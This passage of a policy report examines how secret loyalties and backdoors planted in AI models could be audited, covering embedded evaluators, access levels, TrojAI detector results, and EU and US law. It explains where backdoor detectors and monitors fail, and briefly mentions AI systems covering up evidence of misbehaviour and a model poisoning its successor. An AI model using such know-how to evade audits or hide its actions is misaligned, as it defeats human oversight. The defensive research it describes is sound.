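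Developers sometimes pay for the computing, which leaves salaries as the outside team's main cost. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says OpenAI will pay for the computing used by Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, but won't pay Transluce or its staff. For comparison, METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, which would pay for between two and 17 examinations on this budget.

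Time may be harder to find than money. Six people would need almost five weeks for the smaller job and four months for the larger, so the developer has to give them access long before the release date.

### Public institutes and independent evaluators

Several organisations already employ people with the right skills. The table gives dated figures, because current ones are not available for every organisation. The official figures for the three public bodies are between one and three years old, so they show only rough scale. The sums are not directly comparable, because METR's is money that donors have promised, while the British figure was the government's initial investment.

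| Organisation | Staff or money | Technical work | Work on planted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £100 million at launch (2023); more than 100 technical staff (2025) | Tests leading models and their safeguards | Helped to run the 250-document experiments |
| CAISI, United States | Up to $10 million for its predecessor (fiscal year 2024) | Tests American and foreign models | Measured Chinese state narratives; its parent body, NIST, tested backdoor detectors |
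| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff of all kinds (2025) | Oversees general-purpose models under EU law | Pays METR for advice on loss of control, a different risk |
| METR | About $71 million in commitments over six months (August 2026) | Studies capabilities, monitoring and incidents | No title on the subject in its list of updates to 5 November 2026 |
| Apollo Research | Six people assigned to OpenAI (November 2026) | Tests whether models scheme against their developers | OpenAI pilot covers subversion by the model itself |
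| Transluce | Six-week OpenAI pilot from early December 2026 | Studies model behaviour and builds tools for it | Pilot covers tests for deception, manipulation of people and reward hacking |

The independent evaluators therefore concentrate on misbehaviour that emerges in training and give much less attention to secret loyalties. Much of the work overlaps, since both problems require reading training records and testing checkpoints. But an evaluator looking for a model that resists its developer could miss one that is secretly loyal to the developer's chief executive.

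Funding affects which companies an evaluator can criticise freely. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of leading developers, but it uses large numbers of free tokens that the companies provide. Its contract with the EU AI Office provides a small part of its income.

### The case for more than black-box access

Some detection methods need more than black-box access but less than white-box access. BAIT, for example, needs next-token probabilities but not the weights. Casper and colleagues call this grey-box access, a partial view of the model's internals.

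Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too weak for a rigorous audit. They point out that an auditor with only this access can't try every prompt or examine the parts of a system separately. If an assistant refuses to criticise a politician, the auditor can't tell whether the model or an output filter is responsible. An auditor with the weights can use gradients to search for harmful inputs, alter the model's internal activity, or fine-tune a copy to bring out abilities that safety training has hidden.

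They also give an example close to political slant, in which an auditor wants to know whether a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. The auditor can find cases of this in conversations but can't rule out others. Showing that the model's internal activity contains no information about the user's politics would be much stronger evidence that it doesn't tailor its answers. This is hard to show in practice, because a probe can miss information that is there.

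*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the necessary minimum. The paper argues that this access lets testers see how the actual system behaves, whatever its internal design, and carries less risk of leaks than deeper access.

Experiments have not settled how much white-box access adds. In Anthropic's auditing game, the only team without access to the weights or training data failed, but in AuditBench the best black-box tools beat the white-box tools. Casper and colleagues show convincingly that wider access permits more tests, but not that current auditors would find many more backdoors with it. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, which has an interest in getting such access.

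### Protecting the weights during an audit

Developers worry that an auditor will leak their trade secrets or let someone steal the weights. Stolen weights also endanger the public, because a thief could misuse the model and the developer couldn't recall it. Evaluators are plausible targets. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key it used to run public models. Attackers later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

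Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since rival companies regularly recruit them. They describe three kinds of protection:

- **Remote access.** The auditor sends code to the developer's servers and gets back the results, but can't copy the weights. The auditor can first develop the tests on a mock version. Some results could still help a thief reconstruct the weights, so the two sides need a way to settle disputes over particular requests.
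- **Secure rooms.** The auditor works at the developer's premises on machines that the developer controls. International nuclear inspection works on a similar principle, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries visiting nuclear sites.
- **Legal duties.** Contracts and professional rules punish leaks and forbid conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors in the United States.

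A company that wanted to hide a secret loyalty could run the auditor's code on a clean copy of the model. Remote access therefore works best with the signed hashes and hardware attestation described earlier. An auditor in a secure room has the same problem if the company prepares the machine, so the auditor should compare the model there with the one in service.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give the evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies have started doing this, on different terms.

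Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, although the company may remove customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may describe what Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees.

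METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic has two lower levels, and evaluators at the lowest need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic also pays the consulting company Accenture to evaluate it, although the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators objects in principle to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the companies they assess.

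OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Transluce gets access to a few models, those models' unedited reasoning and selected internal tests, which it says is not comparable to employee-like access. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

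Apollo may talk to authorised employees and suggest others. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

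These limits matter more for secret loyalties than for most other risks, because the person who planted the loyalty may be a senior manager. An engineer who suspects that her boss altered the fine-tuning data would have to reach an assessor through a process that the company runs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that also bar Apollo from publishing information from such a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which is some protection against concealment.

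Embedding Apollo researchers at OpenAI is more promising for tracing ordinary data poisoning. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists checkpoints, source code and training data among the materials that assessors may receive, depending on their task. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold material for security, intellectual property or feasibility reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research had argued earlier, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), that tests of the final model come too late, partly because a misaligned model might try to poison its successor during development.

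By late November, the clearest published example of what deep access yields was METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In it, METR says it could share its main conclusions freely but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, describes the study as separate from the embedded programme. He defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most.

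Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a leading developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that they will spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. The budget above suggests that six people could examine one model for one type of risk in a few months. They couldn't also watch every training run, system prompt and staff request.

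### AI agents as auditors

AI agents can do much of the repetitive work. At 30 careful conversations a day, one person would need about six years to complete the 40,000 in the budget. Agents can also run scanners, read fine-tuning data and group similar alarms. METR used most of its free tokens at Anthropic for data analysis.

Agents are less dependable when they have to decide what to investigate. Even with the best tools in AuditBench, the agent found the hidden behaviour only 58% of the time. Agents also can't replace interviews in which an employee mentions an unusual exception or a missing log. A sensible division of labour is to let agents search widely while people choose the suspected principals, question staff and confirm every accusation.

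The tools also need checking. METR reports that in early 2026 one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Later that year, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks on OpenAI's system and also found new weaknesses. At the salaries assumed above, the second exercise would have cost $36,000–60,000.

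The auditing model may contain a backdoor, a danger Davidson raised about models that screen training data. If the developer uses its latest assistant to audit the next one, both might even serve the same principal. If two auditing models each miss 10% of poisoned examples and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both. But a backdoor shared by both models could make them approve every example that contains a certain phrase.

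Besides using models from different companies, the auditor should record the hash of each auditing model it runs itself, include known poisoned examples in every batch, and have people read a random sample of what the models approved. The known examples would expose a model that has stopped working or approves everything, but not one that wrongly approves only material with a secret trigger. The people reading the random sample might catch that material if the sample is chosen independently of the models' scores, but they will probably still miss a rare trigger.

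METR also argues that companies should treat logging tools as critical to security, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. An auditing agent should therefore be able to read the logs but not edit them.

### Test models and the TrojAI competition

All these auditors need models with known backdoors to practise on. ToxScreen, with 800 models, and AuditBench, with 56, are two such collections. An earlier effort came from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme's results.

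TrojAI began with backdoor detection in 2020 and added backdoor removal in 2022. The organisers trained clean and poisoned models, released some of them and kept others secret. Competing teams submitted their detectors as self-contained software, which the organisers ran on the secret models, so teams could not adjust their detectors to the exact models in the test. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard.

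Many detectors became too closely adapted to each round of the competition. They still worked fairly well when the type of network changed, but small changes in how the organisers had trained the models could make them less reliable. Methods that examined only the weights worked best on small models. As models grew, searching for the trigger became more successful, though it took much more computing. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

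The backdoors in the test models may also have been too easy to detect. Poisoned models in the language-model round of April 2024 had to have an attack success rate above 95% for every trigger. Four teams had detectors with a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0. When the organisers tried these detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores fell in the worst case to roughly the level of guessing. Weak backdoors aren't always harder to find, since the median drop in an earlier round, on answering questions, was less than 0.05. Still, a detector that does well on reliable backdoors may miss a loyalty that appears only occasionally.

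The performance of linear probes also depended on how the organisers planted the backdoor. Their average ROC-AUC was 0.998 when the planted text came immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later in the answer. A collection that used only the first method would make probes look almost perfect.

Clean models caused another problem because they often learn accidental shortcuts that resemble triggers. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans and say that false positives persisted throughout the programme. They recommend that organisations have a dedicated team or certification body test models before using them in critical systems. The areas they say still need work include models with more than seven billion parameters, reasoning models and AI agents, which together cover most of the systems that matter now.

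A new shared collection of test models should include models with occasional slants and broad loyalties, planted by several methods. It should also include at least 300 clean models so that testers can measure false positive rates of around 1%. The organisers should keep a large part of the collection secret and replace models after teams have had many attempts at them. Assuming ten GPU-hours each, fine-tuning 300 clean and 300 manipulated models of moderate size would cost $12,000–24,000, far less than a year's salary for the researcher who designs them.

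## Institutions, legal powers and independence

An institution can build test models with little money and without anyone's permission, but it needs legal power or a strong bargaining position to obtain a developer's training data or force the developer to withdraw a manipulated model. Institutions with that power or position may also have a stake in what an audit finds.

### Who could do each task

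No institution combines full access with specialist staff and independence, so several have to share the work.

| Institution | What it could do best | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Screen training data, sign weights, trace alarms through their own logs | Independence, above all from their own senior managers |
| Model-sharing sites | Scan every upload, record hashes, warn people who downloaded a bad file | The training data; control over copies people have already downloaded |
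| Business buyers | Test the model on their own work; demand records in the contract | Specialist staff and, unless they are large, bargaining power |
| Private auditors | Examine one model in depth | A legal right of access; in many cases, income that doesn't come from the company they audit |
| Government institutes | Test many models, with help from secret intelligence about likely attackers | In most countries, power to compel access; distance from the government of the day |
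| Regulators | Demand documents, impose fines | Technical staff; a test that separates error from intent |
| Journalists and academics | Run slant tests and publish the results without asking anyone | White-box access, logs and money for lawyers |

Model-sharing sites are best placed to screen models efficiently, because one scan of an upload protects everyone who downloads it later. Hugging Face, the largest, already checks files for malicious code, but those checks wouldn't reveal an opinion planted in a model. If a site added a trigger scanner, it should publish the scanner's error rates beside each result, because a "clean" badge alone could lead buyers to skip their own tests.

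The evidence about a deployed model is also spread across several companies. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes the developer that trains a model, the host that runs it and the company that builds an application on it. For example, Mistral developed Mistral Large, and Microsoft hosts it for other companies to build on. If one of those applications began to favour a politician, Mistral would have the training data, Microsoft would have the record of which weights it had loaded, and the company that built the application would have the system prompt. Each company may have promised its customers confidentiality.

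Buyers can obtain some of this evidence by contract. Bill Wright of Everpure argues in MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience* that auditors need to know what data trained a model, how the model changed over time and what it did after deployment. He also wants locked copies of the logs, because an attacker who can alter the logs can destroy the audit trail. Everpure sells data storage, but the advice is sound. A government department or a large bank could make such records a condition of purchase, though a small firm would probably have to accept the developer's standard terms.

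### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data (data poisoning) or pre-trained components (model poisoning). This requirement comes close to a duty to search for manipulation, but it has three limits.

The article applies only to systems intended for listed uses, such as hiring, credit, policing and influencing how people vote. A general chatbot that secretly favoured a candidate would normally fall outside it, because the classification depends on the purpose the provider declares. The article is mainly about attacks by unauthorised third parties, so it fits poisoned web pages better than a loyalty ordered by the provider's own chief executive. Providers don't have to comply yet, because an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December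 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has placed separate duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against cyberattack and report serious incidents. The article doesn't mention backdoors or secret loyalties. A provider could reasonably count a secret loyalty in a chatbot with 100 million users as a systemic risk, but the provider makes the first assessment, and a dishonest one would leave the loyalty out.

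The EU AI Office has stronger powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model if the company's documents are not enough to show compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts and request access to the model through an ordinary programming interface or at a deeper technical level, including its source code. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

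European law already allows the white-box audit that most outside evaluators have to negotiate for. It doesn't oblige the AI Office to look for planted behaviour, and the Office needs grounds to start an audit. A university team with good statistical evidence of slant could help supply those grounds by taking its evidence to the scientific panel.

### The White House accord and the state audit laws

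American federal policy relies on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Trump called it "morally binding", but it sets no consequences for companies that break it, according to MercoPress's *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026).

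The companies promised four layers of control, according to the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent outsider assess the same thing, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The first layer lists cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. It also mentions alignment, so an auditor could interpret it broadly enough to include planted behaviour, but it doesn't require anyone to look for such behaviour.

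The accord's repeated standard is that controls and technology should operate "as intended". That works for accidents and outside attackers, but it fails when a senior manager has planted a loyalty in the model, because the model is then doing what somebody with authority over it intended. An auditor would need a different standard, such as whether the model's behaviour matches what the company has told the public.

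National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord also lacks auditor qualifications, independence standards, testing methods, any duty to publish the reports and a federal agency to supervise compliance. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that companies can "define what counts as safety", MercoPress reports. The board committee is the most useful part of the accord for detecting a secret loyalty, because an auditor can bring it evidence against the chief executive. Its usefulness depends on who chooses its members, which the accord does not specify.

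The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. A shared standard for signed weights or tamper-proof logs would help everyone, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns of antitrust risks. Plaintiffs have already sued the companies for allegedly coordinating to slow AI development.

Illinois now requires safety audits (SB 315), and California enacted laws in autumn 2026 that set up a process for validating AI auditors (SB 813 and AB 1405), according to Crowell & Moring. These laws go beyond the accord's promises and address two of its weaknesses, the lack of compulsory audits and the question of who is qualified to do them. Even a safety audit by a qualified auditor may not include a search for planted behaviour unless its scope requires one, because an auditor can confirm that a company follows its safety plan without checking whose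 interests the model serves. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would include third-party evaluation.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 lets the federal government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Newsday (2026) reports that participation is voluntary and that the examination covers national security risks. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the confidential framework for these reviews. While it stays confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers check models for hidden loyalties, or whose interests those checks consider.

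### Federal rules on what models say

Two American measures deal with the content of AI models' answers. The first, a July 2025 executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The model must be truthful when users want facts, and ideologically neutral, which the order defines partly as not favouring "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The Office of Management and Budget turned these requirements into contract terms in memorandum M-26-04 of 11 December 2025, and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules.

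A secret loyalty to a politician would break the second principle, but the rules include no way to detect one. A vendor can comply by disclosing documents such as its system prompt, specifications and test results, and the order tells agencies to avoid demanding the weights where practicable. That protects trade secrets but discourages the access an auditor would most want. FDD complains that federal agencies can't inspect training datasets or retrieval systems either, because procurement doesn't require vendors to report on them.

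The second measure covers products sold to anyone. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, proposed a *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Its legal basis is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision.

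Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the argument that AI companies market their products as sources of the best available answer, so customers expect accuracy within the limits of the technology. A company that secretly steers answers towards another goal breaks that implied promise, whatever its motive. It can steer answers if it discloses this to users clearly and prominently, but a line in the terms of service is not enough. Ordinary errors don't count as deception, although claiming that a model makes fewer errors than it does might.

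The theory applies clearly to the recipe assistant if its maker took money from Brackley's and hid the deal. It applies less clearly if an outsider poisoned the training data, because the company was then deceived too and didn't steer the recommendations itself. The FTC could still ask what evidence the company had for advertising the recommendations as impartial.

The main difficulty is proving intent. The FTC has no test that separates an honest mistake from deliberate steering, as PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* points out. Paired prompts can show that a model's answers favour one party, but not that anyone intended this. However, the FTC can demand internal documents, and an email ordering a change to the fine-tuning data would be better evidence of intent than even a large sample of answers.

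Critics object more to the idea of a neutral starting point. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, told the FTC that developers can't finish a useful model without choosing which answers to prefer, so there is no purely factual version for steering to depart from. The law firm ZwillGen makes a similar criticism in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026). This is a good objection to punishing any departure from "accuracy". It is a weaker objection to punishing hidden favouritism, because a court can decide whether a company hid a payment for favourable answers without first defining neutrality.

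The FTC's proposal is mainly about ideology. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) quotes the FTC's complaint that Colorado's AI law could push developers to alter answers to avoid discriminatory outcomes. The FTC argues that obeying such a state law is no defence and that federal law probably overrides it. The National Consumer Law Center, in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, replied that the FTC wrongly treats correcting a bias as introducing one. The ACLU (2026) added that some uses of AI are speech or editorial activity, which the US Constitution protects.

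Even a final version would carry limited weight, because a policy statement is normally the least binding guidance an agency can give, as BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026) notes. The FTC's two commissioners both voted to publish the proposal, and the comment period closed on 31 July 2026. PYMNTS reported afterwards that the agency had not finalised it or said when it might. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates (October 26 – November 6, 2026)* describes late-October announcements about retail prices, health plans and impersonation scams, but not the policy statement, so it appears to have still been a proposal at the end of October. The FTC can already bring cases under Section 5 without it, and Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, cites earlier complaints against companies that made deceptive claims about AI products.

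### Foreign influence and the user

FDD thinks the FTC is blaming the wrong party, because foreign governments shape the material that models learn from and retrieve. As evidence that users would seldom notice this influence, it cites a Pew Research Center finding that people click on the sources cited in an AI search summary only 1% of the time. Readers who don't open a source may not learn that it belongs to a state broadcaster.

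FDD asks the FTC to treat undisclosed foreign influence as a possible deception, accept records of data sources as evidence for a company's accuracy claims, and require companies to tell users when an answer relies heavily on an adversarial government's material. FDD compares this last request to existing endorsement rules, under which people must disclose that a seller paid them to recommend its product.

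The comparison fails for training data because a paid endorser knows who paid, while a developer may not know that a page came from a propaganda network. Methods for tracing an answer to training documents are also too unreliable to support a label on each answer. The proposal is much more practical for retrieved pages, because the software has a list of the pages it opened. A company could label state-controlled outlets today, as some video and social media sites have done.

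Someone would still have to decide which governments count as adversaries. Labelling Russian and Chinese outlets but not those of friendly governments would alert users to some slants and make the rest look neutral by comparison. Labelling every government-controlled source, including American ones, would avoid this problem, and the FTC wouldn't have to make a foreign policy judgement. Such a label would also be easier to defend in court as a plain statement of fact. Labels can't help with a loyalty built into a model's weights, because there is no source to label.

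FDD's second request is the most useful for detection, because a developer that keeps records of its major data sources to defend its advertising will also have those records when an investigator needs to trace a poisoned document.

### When the government is the auditor

The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, is concerned that the US executive branch could itself be the attacker. In *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, it argues that the executive has good reason to look for AI models loyal to a foreign state or an AI company, but none to look for models loyal to the executive. The bodies that could test for such loyalties, such as CAISI and the National Security Agency, are all part of the executive branch.

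The executive also has many ways to reward or punish developers. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them, each worth up to $200 million. The Commerce Department grants or refuses export licences for the chips they need, and other departments enforce antitrust law and decide which products agencies may use. When the same government tests models against its own idea of correct behaviour, a company has a reason to work out what the testers want and supply it, even if nobody orders it to. The essay cites officials in the Biden administration who pressed social media companies to remove posts while publicly raising the possibility of antitrust action. Two courts found this probably unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed them without deciding that question, because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue.

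The essay's argument about incentives is persuasive, but it gives no example of a developer changing a model to please an evaluator. The essay also calls government evaluations classified, which overstates their secrecy, since CAISI has published its tests of Chinese models.

There are good reasons to keep the executive's tests, but they don't justify making those tests the only ones. A defender of executive testing could argue that the pressure comes from the contracts and licences, so moving the tests elsewhere would leave most of it in place. Intelligence agencies also know which foreign services are trying to infiltrate AI companies, and an outside tester may not. Finally, any government that buys a model has to check it somehow.

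An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation proposes that Congress create a second evaluator, either in the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive on Congress's behalf, or in a new body with similar protection. The evaluator would have a legal right to test both the models used in government and their commercial versions, and would report to Congress. The main weakness is that Congress also has political interests, and the same party often controls it and the presidency. Giving both parties' leaders the full results at the same time would reduce that risk. Current detection rates don't support the essay's suggestion that a tested company could truthfully tell officials that nobody can insert a loyalty into its models undetected.

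Other remedies could start sooner, such as publishing the test sets so that anyone can see whether the government's questions are slanted. Developers could then train their models to pass, so an evaluator can first publish only the scoring rules, half the questions and a hash of the other half. It can release the hidden half after the test so that anyone can check whether questions were swapped. The part published first should name the principals tested, who should include the sitting president.

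Using several auditors also helps, provided they work differently. Suppose each of three auditors detects 40% of manipulated models. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that at least one of them detects a given model is

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

If all three auditors use the same tools and prompts, their combined chance of detecting manipulation stays close to 40%. Three independent auditors who each wrongly flag 5% of clean models would also wrongly flag about 14% in total, so they need an agreed way to settle disagreements. They should also have different funders. Stein and colleagues cite experience from other industries that monitoring paid for by the companies being monitored can be poor without the right incentives.

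Another option is to separate testing from purchasing. The testing body would apply published criteria and tell the buying agency only whether a model had met them, and officials who negotiate contracts would have no say in the test questions. This would cost little and need no new institution, but it would not change export licensing or antitrust enforcement. Recent American policy has moved the other way. In October 2026 Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy, which brings together people who investigate AI companies and people who buy from them. Crowell & Moring lists its leaders as the director of national intelligence, the FTC's chairman, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. Its first task is only a report, due around the start of February 2027.

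A legislative evaluator would be the best of these remedies for models that the government uses, because only it would have both a right of access and independence from the executive. Until Congress acts, universities and non-profits can run published slant tests on the commercial versions, which congressional staff already use.

### How a finding should travel

Suppose a university team finds that a supermarket's recipe assistant, built on an open-weight model, recommends Brackley's whenever a message contains a particular phrase. The team should first repeat the test on a reference model, since a public accusation is hard to take back. It should then send the developer the prompts, answers, dates and the hash of the weights. It should also lodge a copy with a government institute or another trusted third party, because the person who receives the report at the company may answer to the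 person who planted the backdoor. If the evidence points to senior management, the report should go first to the board's independent committee and a regulator.

The developer should next warn the hosts and application companies, giving them the hash of each affected version so they can check their own copies. The supermarket can then switch models or block the phrase. For an open-weight model, the sharing site should put a warning on the download page and, if it has a record of the accounts that downloaded the file, contact them.

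Soon after that, the public should learn which versions are affected and what the backdoor does, but the trigger can be published later, since anyone who knows it could use it. Software security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. The same period would suit a dormant backdoor, but it would be far too long for a model that was slanting its answers to voters a month before an election. Publishing early would do little harm in that case, because there is no secret trigger to exploit.

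The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require companies to report manipulation only in some cases. Once the AI Act's postponed duties apply, providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. A serious incident means death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A backdoor discovered before it causes such harm does not count. SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Unauthorised modification of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A planted preference for a politician would almost never qualify, and if the chief executive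 had approved the change, the company could argue that it was authorised.

Voluntary bodies fill little of the gap. The AI Incident Database and similar projects gather cases mainly from news reports and other public sources, so they miss anything that a company finds but doesn't disclose. The CVE list, the standard public catalogue of security flaws, was built around software bugs and has no obvious place for a model that favours one party. Member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats with each other, but outsiders don't see it.

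Stein and colleagues recommend that governments collect reports of near-misses as well as harm, and link each report to data on how people used the system. They also suggest an ombudsman to whom citizens could report problems. Companies would share more if the reports stayed confidential, but in other industries where governments have promised complete confidentiality, commercial interests have conflicted with public safety. A time limit would be a reasonable compromise. A developer could report a planted behaviour in confidence and have 90 days to warn its customers and repair the model, knowing from the start that the authority would then publish the report.
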